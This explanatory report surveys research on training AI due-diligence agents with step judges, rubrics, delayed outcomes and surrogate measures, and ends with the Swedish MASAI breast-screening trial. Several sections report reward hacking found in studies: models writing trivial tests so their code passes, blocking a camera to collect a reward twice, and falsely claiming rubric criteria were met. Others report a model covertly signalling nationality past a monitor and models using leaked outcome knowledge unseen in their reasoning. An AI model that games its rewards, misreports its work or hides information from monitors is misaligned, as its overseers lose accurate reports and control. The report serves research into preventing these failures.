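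Training a model with a step judge has proved harder than using one to pick answers. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek abandoned step judges while developing its R1 model, partly because it was hard to define a step and to tell whether it was correct. DeepSeek also found that models learned to exploit the judge.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) traced much of this exploitation to adding up the scores for all the steps. Because the judge scored planning steps highly, their model learned to plan without ever solving the problem. The researchers then counted only the lowest score. Suppose a review has 40 sound steps worth +1 each and a false conclusion worth −1. The total is 39, and 20 more routine steps would raise it to 59, but the lowest score would stay at −1. With this change, training on the judge's step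 scores worked about as well as training on verified answers. Their best model came from adding verified answers for about 10% of the problems. In diligence, planted issues could serve as those verified answers.

Taking the lowest score doesn't solve the problem of omissions. If the agent never compares the shipping records with the tax returns, that comparison can't receive a low score unless the judge notices it is missing.

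### Rewarding foresight instead of results

An agent that works in several steps can also use an early step to make a later grade easier to earn. In diligence, it might write its own list of tax questions, leave out any about sales to other states, and then answer every question on the list correctly. If training rewards the earlier steps for the good final grade, the agent learns to write easy lists.

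MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that incentive. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, reward each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. The agent gets no credit for later rewards. If rᵢ is the immediate reward for step i and Aᵢ is the overseer's forecast, the agent learns to maximise:

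ordinary reinforcement learning: rᵢ + expected sum of later rewards

MONA: rᵢ + Aᵢ

The overseer of the tax review would grade the list of questions on its own merits before the agent answered any of them, so training would not have to be delayed until the outcome was known. An overseer who didn't notice that other states were missing might still approve the list, but the agent would gain nothing from having made the later work easier.

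Farquhar and colleagues tested almost exactly this situation in programming. A model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial, and its programs did badly on proper tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned a lower reward in training but wrote better programs.

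In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model signalled nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

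The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent could block a camera and collect its reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs under ordinary training and in none under MONA. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. The agent still didn't cheat, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath's training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, so the agent may have needed more training.

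MONA's protection also prevents the agent from learning any strategy whose value the overseer doesn't foresee, even a very good one. If some odd pattern in payroll records predicted hidden liabilities, outcome-based training could eventually teach an agent to look for it, but MONA could do so only if the overseer could see why it was worth checking. For that reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor by other means.

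MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. If the agent falsely reports that there is no tax problem and the overseer believes it, the agent gets full approval.

Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation targets that kind of false reassurance, but Farquhar and colleagues argue that using simulated outcomes brings back the incentive to cheat over several steps. In a variant of the loan experiment, they based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality covertly through the summary's tone.

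Both results can be true because they concern different failures. If a developer simulated deals and counted only the buyer's losses, an agent might learn to write reports so alarming that no simulated buyer went through with a purchase. It would help to count missed good deals too, which Liang and colleagues' utility formula partly does by scoring a good purchase above no purchase. Farquhar and colleagues would rather not grade the agent on simulated outcomes, and would use better oversight to find single-step errors.

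### Rubrics written by experts

A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular task, usually with weights. Training on rubrics has become common for professional work, where answers are too varied to check against a key. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) was an early statement of the method, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes its spread to open-ended tasks. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to agents, using feedback from subject experts.

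The reward is the weighted share of criteria that a grader, usually another language model, considers satisfied:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A rubric for the scale-maker might give 5 points for identifying the California debt, 3 for estimating it and 1 for recommending a settlement with the state. A report that did only the first two would score 8/9, or 0.89. Partial credit gives the agent more to learn from than a single pass or fail, but the expert must already know about the debt to write the rubric.

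### Learning to satisfy the grader

Rubric training can go wrong because the grader misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on medical and scientific questions with a weak or a strong grader, then had three leading models from different companies check the grades.

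With the weak grader, training scores rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. At regular intervals during training, the researchers measured the share of newly passed criteria that the whole panel rejected. In medicine, that share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader improved and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong grader kept improving.

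Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, each of which is easy to imagine in diligence:

| Grader's mistake | Share of false passes | Possible example in diligence |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | The report names the California debt but not the amount, and the criterion requires both |
| Assumes something the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | The report lists California shipments, and the grader assumes it identified the tax |
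| Accepts something merely related | 29.4% | A comment on Nevada sales tax passes as a finding about California |

Another problem was that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9% depended on whether it was true or on leaving something out. When the panel compared the strongly graded medical model with the original, untrained one, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions if they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% if they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

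This should worry a buyer somewhat less than a patient, because a diligence review that misses an issue fails by being incomplete. But the agent was becoming more complete only as measured by the rubric. A diligence agent trained this way might mention every liability on the rubric's list, yet raise so many false alarms that the real liabilities are hard to find. The judges who worked without a rubric were also AI models, so their verdict on quality isn't conclusive.

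Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found a similar pattern in chat, science and medicine, where some aspects of quality declined as the total score rose. They reduced these declines by comparing answers on each aspect separately before combining the results, so that an aspect with many criteria could not outweigh the others.

Models can also learn to claim work they haven't done. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in rubric training increasingly stated that its answers met the criteria, even when the derivation or explanation the question asked for was missing, and the grader often accepted these claims. The paper's stricter grading gave no credit for a criterion if the supporting passage was missing or contained no answer. Smyth and colleagues found that agents already overstate how many files they have read, and a grader that accepts such statements would train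 them to do it more.

Late in that training, all eight of the model's answers received full marks on 41.2% of questions. Common training methods have a model attempt each task several times and reward each attempt relative to the group's average. If eight reviews of the scale-maker all get full marks for reporting "no tax problem", the agent learns nothing from them, even if only one opened the shipping records.

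### Checking the grader before training

Most of these studies use a stronger grader as a stand-in for the truth. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could compute the truth exactly. A small model explained why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request, and a program worked out which facts had determined the decision.

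Training on exact grades raised the quality of explanations on unfamiliar rules from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. The researchers then tried flawed graders. One checked that an explanation included enough relevant facts but didn't penalize irrelevant ones, so the model learned to pad its explanations, citing eight facts in one case where three mattered. This grader scored the explanations at 0.940, while their true quality fell to 0.667. Another grader checked only the decision and gave full marks almost immediately, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

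They could predict these failures before training by measuring how often a grader picked the worse of two explanations. The rate was 50%, the same as chance, for the grader that checked only decisions, and 21% for the grader that ignored padding. In ten repeat runs with different models and settings, the grader that ignored padding always lowered true quality, but by amounts that varied too much to predict.

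A developer of diligence agents could run the same check with planted issues, giving the grader pairs of reports on the same data room, one that found a planted debt and one that missed it, and counting how often the grader preferred the wrong report. This takes days, and the developer can fix or replace a bad grader before using it to train an agent.

The check covers only the issues in the test. Arunkumar and colleagues also studied a grader whose copy of the access rules lacked one important rule. The grader got 10% of all decisions wrong, yet preferred the worse explanation in only 4% of pairs. A rubric with no criterion for sales to other states could look just as good on average but fail in every case like the scale-maker's.

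Developers can also make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) finds and repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues found a possible signal for when to stop training. They measured how likely the model was, without seeing the rubric, to write the answers it would give if it could see the rubric. When this likelihood stopped rising, real quality had usually stopped rising too.

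### Can approval stand in for the outcome?

Defenders of process-based training say that it works today, without waiting for auditors, and keeps agents to methods that people understand. Critics reply that judges can't penalise omissions they don't notice. If so, an agent could get excellent grades for years while overlooking the same kind of debt in every deal.

The objection is weaker when the judge sees the agent's steps as well as its report. A tax specialist can require every review to compare the states a company ships to with the states where it files returns, without knowing whether the scale-maker owes California anything. The judge can then check the log for that comparison and penalise the agent for skipping it, even if the company turns out to owe nothing. This works for any liability that specialists already know how to look for, which probably includes most tax and contract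 problems.

Comparing several attempts also helps, because a problem is much easier to confirm than to find. If one review out of eight finds the California debt and cites the shipping records, a lawyer can verify it in minutes. That review gets a higher reward than the group's average, and the seven that missed the debt get a lower one. An agent with a 10% chance of finding the debt on each attempt has a 57% chance of finding it at least once in eight independent attempts (1 − 0.9⁸). The lawyer has to verify each finding, or the agent will learn to invent debts.

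If the chance per attempt is 1%, the figure drops to 8%. Repeated attempts also often miss the same problem, as they did in Hahn and colleagues' finance test. When the judge misses it too, all the reviews get the same grade, and training doesn't correct the error.

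## Training experiments that use outcomes once they arrive

If the judge grading an agent's review misses the same debt as the agent, only a later event, such as an auditor's bill, can reveal the mistake. A developer can store each review, wait for that event, and then train the agent on the result. Researchers have done this successfully with public events that resolve within a day. They have also trained models on past events with horizons of weeks or months, and on a simulated business quarter. No published experiment appears to have waited years for an outcome.

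### Store, wait, reward, update

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a training system that repeats the same cycle every day:

1. At 8 p.m., the agent receives 500 yes-or-no questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F.
2. It makes four attempts at each question. In each attempt it searches the web at least once and states a probability.
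3. The system stores the full record of every attempt, including the searches and what they returned.
4. At 8.30 p.m. the next day, the system looks up what happened and adds a reward to each stored record.
5. It then updates the model, so that attempts that did better than the average for their question become more likely.

The reward is −(p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

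Han and colleagues trained three small open models this way for eight days, then tested the version saved after each day on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose, and the models' stated probabilities came closer to how often the events happened. On a separate set of more varied questions, all three models beat their untrained versions. This is good evidence that a model can learn from a reward that arrives after its work is finished, but the delay was only one day.

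A delay of years would cause trouble at two points in the cycle, starting with the lookup of answers. On average, 35.65% of the questions had no answer at the scheduled time, and the system discarded them. If a law firm discarded deals with no known outcome after a year, almost all the deals it kept would be ones with claims, so it would have to wait long enough to include deals without claims too.

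The delay also affects the update. After one day, the model in training is almost the same as the one that made the stored attempts, but after three years that earlier model will probably have been retired.

### Scoring a forecast about a tax claim

Suppose an agent has to state the chance that a company will face a tax claim within three years of closing. The squared error in FutureWorld's reward, (p − y)², is called the Brier score, and lower is better. The log score is ln(p) if the claim arrives and ln(1 − p) if it does not, and a score closer to zero is better. If 10% of such companies face a claim, the scores are:

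| Forecast | Brier score if a claim arrives | Brier score if none does | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.098 | −0.47 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.090 | −0.33 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.130 | −0.44 |

Under both the Brier score and the log score, an agent gets its best average score by stating the true probability, so it has no reason to overstate or understate the risk. The log score penalizes false confidence more heavily. If the true probability is 10%, saying 1% makes the average Brier score 9% worse and the average log score 44% worse. If an agent says 0% and a claim arrives, the Brier penalty is 1 and the log penalty is infinite, so developers who use the log score usually forbid forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

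These scores are a weak measure of how well an agent reads a data room when claims are rare. If 10% of companies have a claim, an agent could score 0.090 by predicting 10% for every company without opening a file. An agent that correctly sorted the companies into a riskier half, with an 18% chance of a claim, and a safer half, with a 2% chance, would score 0.084. An overseer would need about 410 deals with known results to show, at the usual 80% power, that the second agent was better.

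### Forecasts over weeks and months

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used longer forecast horizons, from days to several weeks. They generated 5,120 training questions from news articles and let an open model, Qwen3-32B, see only articles published before each forecast date. A separate model with access to later news determined what had happened, and the reward was the forecast's log score.

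They then tested the model on 293 questions people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Training improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179, while a model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so the untrained model did barely better than that. Much of the gain came from more realistic confidence, as the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 22 percentage points to 10.

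All the events happened after the model's original training data ended, so it could not remember them. Their outcomes were already known when the experiment's training began. The experiment is therefore good evidence that outcomes are useful for training, but it did not test a system that has to wait for them.

An earlier experiment, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), used a smaller model and questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with the Brier score as the reward. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts by the trained model scored 0.190, which was better than the untrained model (0.215) and o1, then a leading OpenAI model (0.202), but much worse than the market's prices (0.151). The questions differ from those in *Future-as-Label*, so comparing 0.190 with 0.179 does not show which method is better.

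Two problems in the Polymarket experiment would probably be worse in diligence. The usual training method divides each reward by the spread of rewards among attempts at the same question, which shrinks the rare, large penalty for being confidently wrong. With that division, 39% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and some were exactly 0% or 100%. Without it, 8% were in those ranges, although the model sometimes wrote gibberish. An agent that always reports "no tax problem" is right about most companies, so its developer needs to keep the full penalty for missing the exceptions.

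The researchers also used each question only once, because the model memorised the answers on repeated passes. A firm with a few hundred old deals could not make up for having so few by training on them repeatedly.

The experiment closest to due diligence is *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026). US public companies must describe their risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The researchers turned those descriptions into 6,109 dated questions, such as whether a betting company would report leaving a state because of a new ban. A model then read later filings to find the answers. Training improved Qwen3-32B's Brier score on 500 later questions from 0.238 to 0.198. GPT-5 scored 0.199 without this training, and always predicting the average rate scored 0.224. The trained model did best on legal and regulatory events, scoring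 0.109, but there were only 41 of them.

The answers depend on what companies choose to disclose, so a risk that came true but never appeared in a filing is counted as not having come true. The questions also start from risks the company has already described. The scale-maker's managers did not know they owed California sales tax, so their filing would not have led to a question about it. The horizons were short too, and one example ran from November 2024 to June 2025.

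### Why three years is harder than three weeks

A firm with 500 deals a year that asks one question about each would need ten years to collect as many training questions as *Future-as-Label* used, and three more years to get the last answers. It could collect them in about a year by asking ten questions about each deal. Some of those would resolve within months, such as whether the largest customer renews its contract. But answers about the same company are related, so the agent would learn less from ten of them than from ten answers about different companies. The questions that resolve quickly would also help it learn more about customers than about hidden tax debts.

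In all these forecasting experiments, someone else wrote the questions. A diligence agent has to identify the issues itself, and a model that gives an excellent estimate when asked about sales tax in California may never raise the issue unprompted. The forecasts also didn't affect the events, whereas a diligence warning can prevent the claim it predicts. A developer who then recorded the outcome as "no claim" would penalise the agent for an effective warning.

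A model could probably learn better three-year probabilities from three-year outcomes if a developer had enough of them and conditions stayed similar. The results over days and weeks do not show that the model would find more hidden liabilities.

### Ninety days of delayed consequences

SMB Bench tests whether agents notice the delayed effects of their own decisions. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had agents buy fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler over 90 days. Each morning, the agent reads the sales records and its own notes, then orders stock. It can also have missing goods bought locally, at about 2.5 times the wholesale price, so that restaurant customers get their full orders.

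In two-thirds of the tasks, customers who receive short deliveries order less in the following weeks. After three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short, a customer's orders fall by two-thirds. The agent sees only the falling orders and has to work out the cause.

Only three of 16 leading models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 a quarter. GPT-6 Astra made $7,749, Gemini 4 Carbon $7,703 and Claude Fable 5.2 $7,275. A program based on wholesalers' usual practices made $10,795.

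Bansal and colleagues examined 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of them (21.4%), the model wrote that its own shortfalls had caused the fall in orders. In 12 (3.7%), it also protected all six customers within three days of writing so. The 3.7% excludes protection that a model had set up at the start, so it understates how many runs protected their customers. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was protecting 93.5% of its customers' product lines by day 14.

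Still, models often failed to act on what they had written. After seven days without broccoli, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage but kept ordering too little, and ran out on nine of the next ten days. In the finance tests, agents found the buyer's right to choose the closing date but did not use it. A firm that tells an agent about a missed California debt should therefore confirm that the agent checks other states in its next review, even if the agent has written "check other states" in its notes.

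Learning is easier in the simulation than in diligence. Every run ends after 90 simulated days, with a profit figure that includes an estimate of future orders already lost. In a real acquisition, the debt might surface after three years or never. Agents performed poorly even under the easier conditions, which is a reason to doubt that they will learn unaided from three-year feedback. However, all six simulated businesses are produce wholesalers, so the result may not carry over to legal work.

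### Training from archived runs

Bansal and colleagues also used the archive to train an open model, Qwen3.8-27B. They restored a simulated business to a morning between day 60 and day 85 of an old run by a leading model, then had Qwen finish the quarter four times. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if its profit beat the old run's and 0 otherwise. The attempts shared the same past and the same later chance events, so differences in profit came from what Qwen did after that morning.

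After 64 such attempts, they tested the model on a business that they had kept out of training. The trained and untrained versions received the same instructions and each played 12 quarters:

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average result per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times it withdrew customers' protection, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters that lost more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
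| How often its reasoning recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |

Training made the model more consistent without making it noticeably better at diagnosis. It is uncertain whether training raised profit. The trained version led by $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of about $700 to a gain of about $3,700. On another business, which the researchers had used during development, the trained version led by $1,203, but only because one of the untrained version's runs failed and counted as a $25,000 loss. Among completed runs, the trained version was about $860 behind.

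The trained model protected customers consistently, but this exposed another weakness. It kept too little stock and spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. A diligence agent that learned to chase every possible tax debt might likewise run out of time to review contracts.

Copying the old runs worked much worse than continuing them. The researchers trained a different open model to imitate 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs. When it had to finish quarters from day 60, 17 of its 24 attempts ended in errors, and none beat the old run. They suspect this happened because the archive recorded the leading models' actions but not the private reasoning behind them. A law firm should therefore keep the data room and the state of the review at each stage, as well as the log of the old agent's actions. It could then restore the review of the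 scale-maker to the moment after the agent opened the shipping spreadsheet and reward the attempts that go on to look for a California return.

Making rewards proportional to money also caused problems. A failed run counted as a loss of about $65,000, which made the other three attempts look excellent even when they had done badly. The share of runs the model completed fell to 69%, compared with 94% under the yes-or-no reward, although the two training methods also differed in other ways. Similarly, if one of four diligence reviews missed a $500 million fraud, the other three could earn a large reward even if they all missed an $800,000 tax debt.

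### When the agent already knows how the deal ended

Replaying old data rooms with a new agent avoids the wait for outcomes, but the agent may have read about the deals during training, and telling it to forget them doesn't fully solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions, some of which had resolved before the models' training data ended. The models did much better on those questions, and instructing them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed just 48% of the gap.

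The models' written reasoning seldom mentioned later events, so an overseer who read it would have found little sign of cheating. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder to suppress, which is another reason to replay obscure deals.

Even a vague memory of an outcome can make an agent's forecasts look more accurate than they should. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models leaked knowledge as moving a forecast some fraction w of the way towards the truth. Suppose that, without leaked knowledge, an agent would give a 10% chance of a claim that did arrive, for a Brier score of 0.81. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, it becomes 55% and the score falls to 0.20. In general, leakage removes a share 1 − (1 − w)² of the error,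 so half the leaked information gives three-quarters of the benefit. The distortion is largest for outcomes that were both surprising and widely reported, as at Autonomy and Frank.

Developers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable, because a model legitimately has more information about the period just before the cutoff. Four of five leading models failed such a check on questions whose answers they could not have seen. Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone cannot distinguish leakage from skill, however many questions a developer adds.

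They recommend using an outside reference, such as an older model whose training ended before any of the outcomes were known. A firm could measure the new agent's lead over the older model first on deals whose problems became public before the new agent's training ended, and then on deals whose problems became public later. Any extra lead on the first set would be an estimate of leakage, provided that, without leakage, the passage of time would affect both models' performance equally.

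Live web search should stay off during a replay, even with a date limit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic. Financial databases can also leak later information. Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer show the original figures. A stored copy of the data room avoids both problems.

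### Which old deals a firm can replay

The choice of deals can reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 on settled questions can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, if a firm replays only deals that ended in disputes, the agent can learn that every data room contains a serious problem.

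The firm should use every deal that closed in a period long enough ago for most problems to have surfaced, including deals with no known problems. Failed companies may still be missing because their records are lost. If the new agent reports a debt that never surfaced, a specialist should check it before the firm treats it as a false alarm.

Confidentiality narrows the choice further. Agreements with sellers commonly restrict how advisers may use the files, and may require advisers to return or destroy them if the deal falls through. A firm can avoid sending documents to an outside developer by training a model on its own machines, and the model in the SEC experiment is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. But even then, a model trained on one client's contracts might later reveal them to another client.

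The law may also have changed since the deal. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 50.7% cite law since amended or repealed. It then tested 13 models on questions from such cases. Reading today's text instead of the text in force at the time lowered the models' scores by 0.25 points out of 10 for amended law and 0.79 for repealed law. Scores fell by 0.45 points where the rule itself had changed and did not fall where only the wording had changed.

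An agent can also make the opposite mistake of applying old law to a new deal. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, LawShift, on which leading models reverted to outdated legal concepts after a statute changed. Replays could strengthen that habit, for example by rewarding an agent for ignoring remote sales when the data room predates the *Wayfair* decision.

When the law has changed since a deal, a firm can keep two labels for that deal. The first records what the company owed under the law at the time, for measuring how well the agent would have done then. The second records a specialist's opinion of what the same facts would mean today, for training. The second label is more useful for future deals, but no auditor will ever confirm it.

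### Early signs in place of final outcomes

A developer can also look for an early sign of the final outcome, which statisticians call a surrogate. Suppose a firm wants to compare agents A and B by the problems that buyers find in the first six months, instead of waiting for every claim over six years. It could use old deals to learn how often each pattern of early problems led to later claims, and apply those rates to the new deals. The result is a surrogate index. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions for using one, which in this example mean:

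- **Unconfoundedness:** A and B reviewed comparable deals, as they would if the firm assigned deals at random.
- **Surrogacy:** among similar deals with the same early problems, A's and B's reviews lead to later claims equally often.
- **Comparability:** early problems predict later claims in the new deals as well as they did in the old ones.

A strong correlation is not enough. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes the opposite belief as a common misunderstanding. Suppose that 20% of old deals with an early problem later produced a claim, compared with 5% of the others. If A's reviews leave early problems in 20% of deals, the index predicts later claims on 8% of deals (0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5%). If B's reviews leave early problems in 5% of deals, the index predicts later claims on about 6%.

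But the old pattern may have arisen because hurried teams missed both contract problems, which surface early, and tax problems, which surface late. If B is better than A only at contracts, its true rate of later claims is still 8%, despite the apparent improvement. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such a hidden common cause can make an effect look larger than it is. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, the early sign improves while the final outcome gets worse.

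Internet companies have the most experience with this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants agreed that early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The simplest surrogate, an early reading of the same outcome, was also often hard to beat. In diligence, that reading would be the number of claims in the first year.

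They also described exceptions. When Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait for some users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. Early readings also work poorly for infrequent, one-time events, such as a claim after an acquisition. The participants preferred to learn surrogates from long experiments. Few platforms have enough of these, even though the large ones run over 10,000 experiments a year, and a law firm will have far fewer.

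Early signs are more useful when a system keeps correcting its estimates as later results arrive. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) did this for podcast recommendations at Spotify, where the goal was listening over 60 days. The system uses the complete histories of older podcasts to learn how each day's listening relates to the final total. It then updates its estimate for a new podcast every day and tracks the estimate's uncertainty. This did better than relying on an early sign alone or waiting the full 60 days. In an earlier version, *Impatient Bandits* (2023), a system that used only the second day's listening did about as well for the first month and then fell behind.

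An insurer with many completed policies could try the same with notices, tax letters and customer complaints. It would have to assume that policies stay comparable over years instead of weeks. Spotify can also observe listening every day, while a hidden tax debt may produce no sign until an auditor writes.

Training on an early sign is riskier than measuring with one, because the agent can learn to improve the sign without improving the outcome. Before their main experiment, Bansal and colleagues rewarded an agent for each morning's decision about restocking onions. The reward rose during training, but profit over 90 days fell because the agent's larger onion orders used up cash and storage that other products needed.

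In diligence, the buyer can often look for the actual problems early instead of relying on the early sign. After closing, it controls the company's records and can question the staff without the seller's permission. With its clients' agreement, a firm could pick a random sample of completed deals and pay tax specialists to compare shipments with tax returns in every state three months after closing. The specialists would miss some problems too, but they could find the scale-maker's debt almost three years before the auditor.

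## Breast screening: trials that waited for the misses of AI-assisted reading

No published study appears to have followed AI-assisted diligence reviews until the problems they missed came to light. Swedish researchers have followed AI-assisted mammogram readings until missed cancers came to light. As in diligence, most cases are clean, and a miss usually goes unnoticed until something goes wrong. The main difference is that Sweden registers nearly every breast cancer, while nobody keeps a register of what buyers discover after an acquisition.

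### Cancers diagnosed between screenings

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Researchers count interval cancers by matching screening records with cancer registers. The Swedish breast cancer register covers nearly all new diagnoses and receives 98.5% of them within a year, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*.

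An interval cancer, like an insurance claim, does not prove that the reviewer missed anything, because some cancers grow after the screening and others don't show up on the image. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and judged 31% of the cancers potentially missed. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* reports 13% for a British group. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists classified 17% of 46 cases as misses, found no sign of cancer in 41%, and saw faint signs in the rest. They knew that every woman had later developed cancer, so hindsight may have made some signs look clearer than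 they were.

A randomised trial can compare two reading methods without determining which cancers were visible. Cancers nobody could have seen should be about equally common in both groups, so a large enough difference in interval cancers must come from the reading method.

### How MASAI divided the work

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) enrolled women at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe its procedure and first results in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. After each woman's mammogram, software randomly assigned her images to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Only 127 of the first 80,160 women opted out. Before each session, every radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, which kept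 the best readers from becoming concentrated in one group.

In the AI-supported group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. Radiologists saw the score and made the final decision. For scores of 8 and above, they could also see marks that the program had placed on suspicious areas. The first 39,996 women in this group included 306 whose images the program couldn't score. The others divided as follows:

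| AI score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

The AI-supported group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the standard group's 83,231. In due diligence, a law firm could similarly have one lawyer read the folders an agent rates as low-risk and two read the rest.

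Of the cancers found, 85% were in the 7% of examinations with the top score. The table can't show how many cancers the AI-supported group missed, because only one radiologist read each examination with a low score, and that radiologist knew the score was low.

### The early results and the late one

The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women. Standard screening normally found about five cancers per 1,000 women, and they could have halted the trial if AI-supported reading had found as few as three. It found 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the standard group. They had these figures in September 2022, 17 months after the trial began. In the full trial, AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers, with a 95% interval of 9% to 51%, according to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*

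The interval cancers took much longer. The last women completed their two years of follow-up in December 2024, according to Lund University's *AI-supported breast cancer screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the result 13 months later, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, nearly five years after the first woman joined. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the underlying counts:

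| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the medical term for recall, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared.

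The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial mainly tested whether AI increased interval cancers by more than 20%, and narrowly ruled that out. The announcement carried by ecancer credits AI with a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. Confirming a true 12% reduction would take about 570,000 women per group at the usual 80% power.

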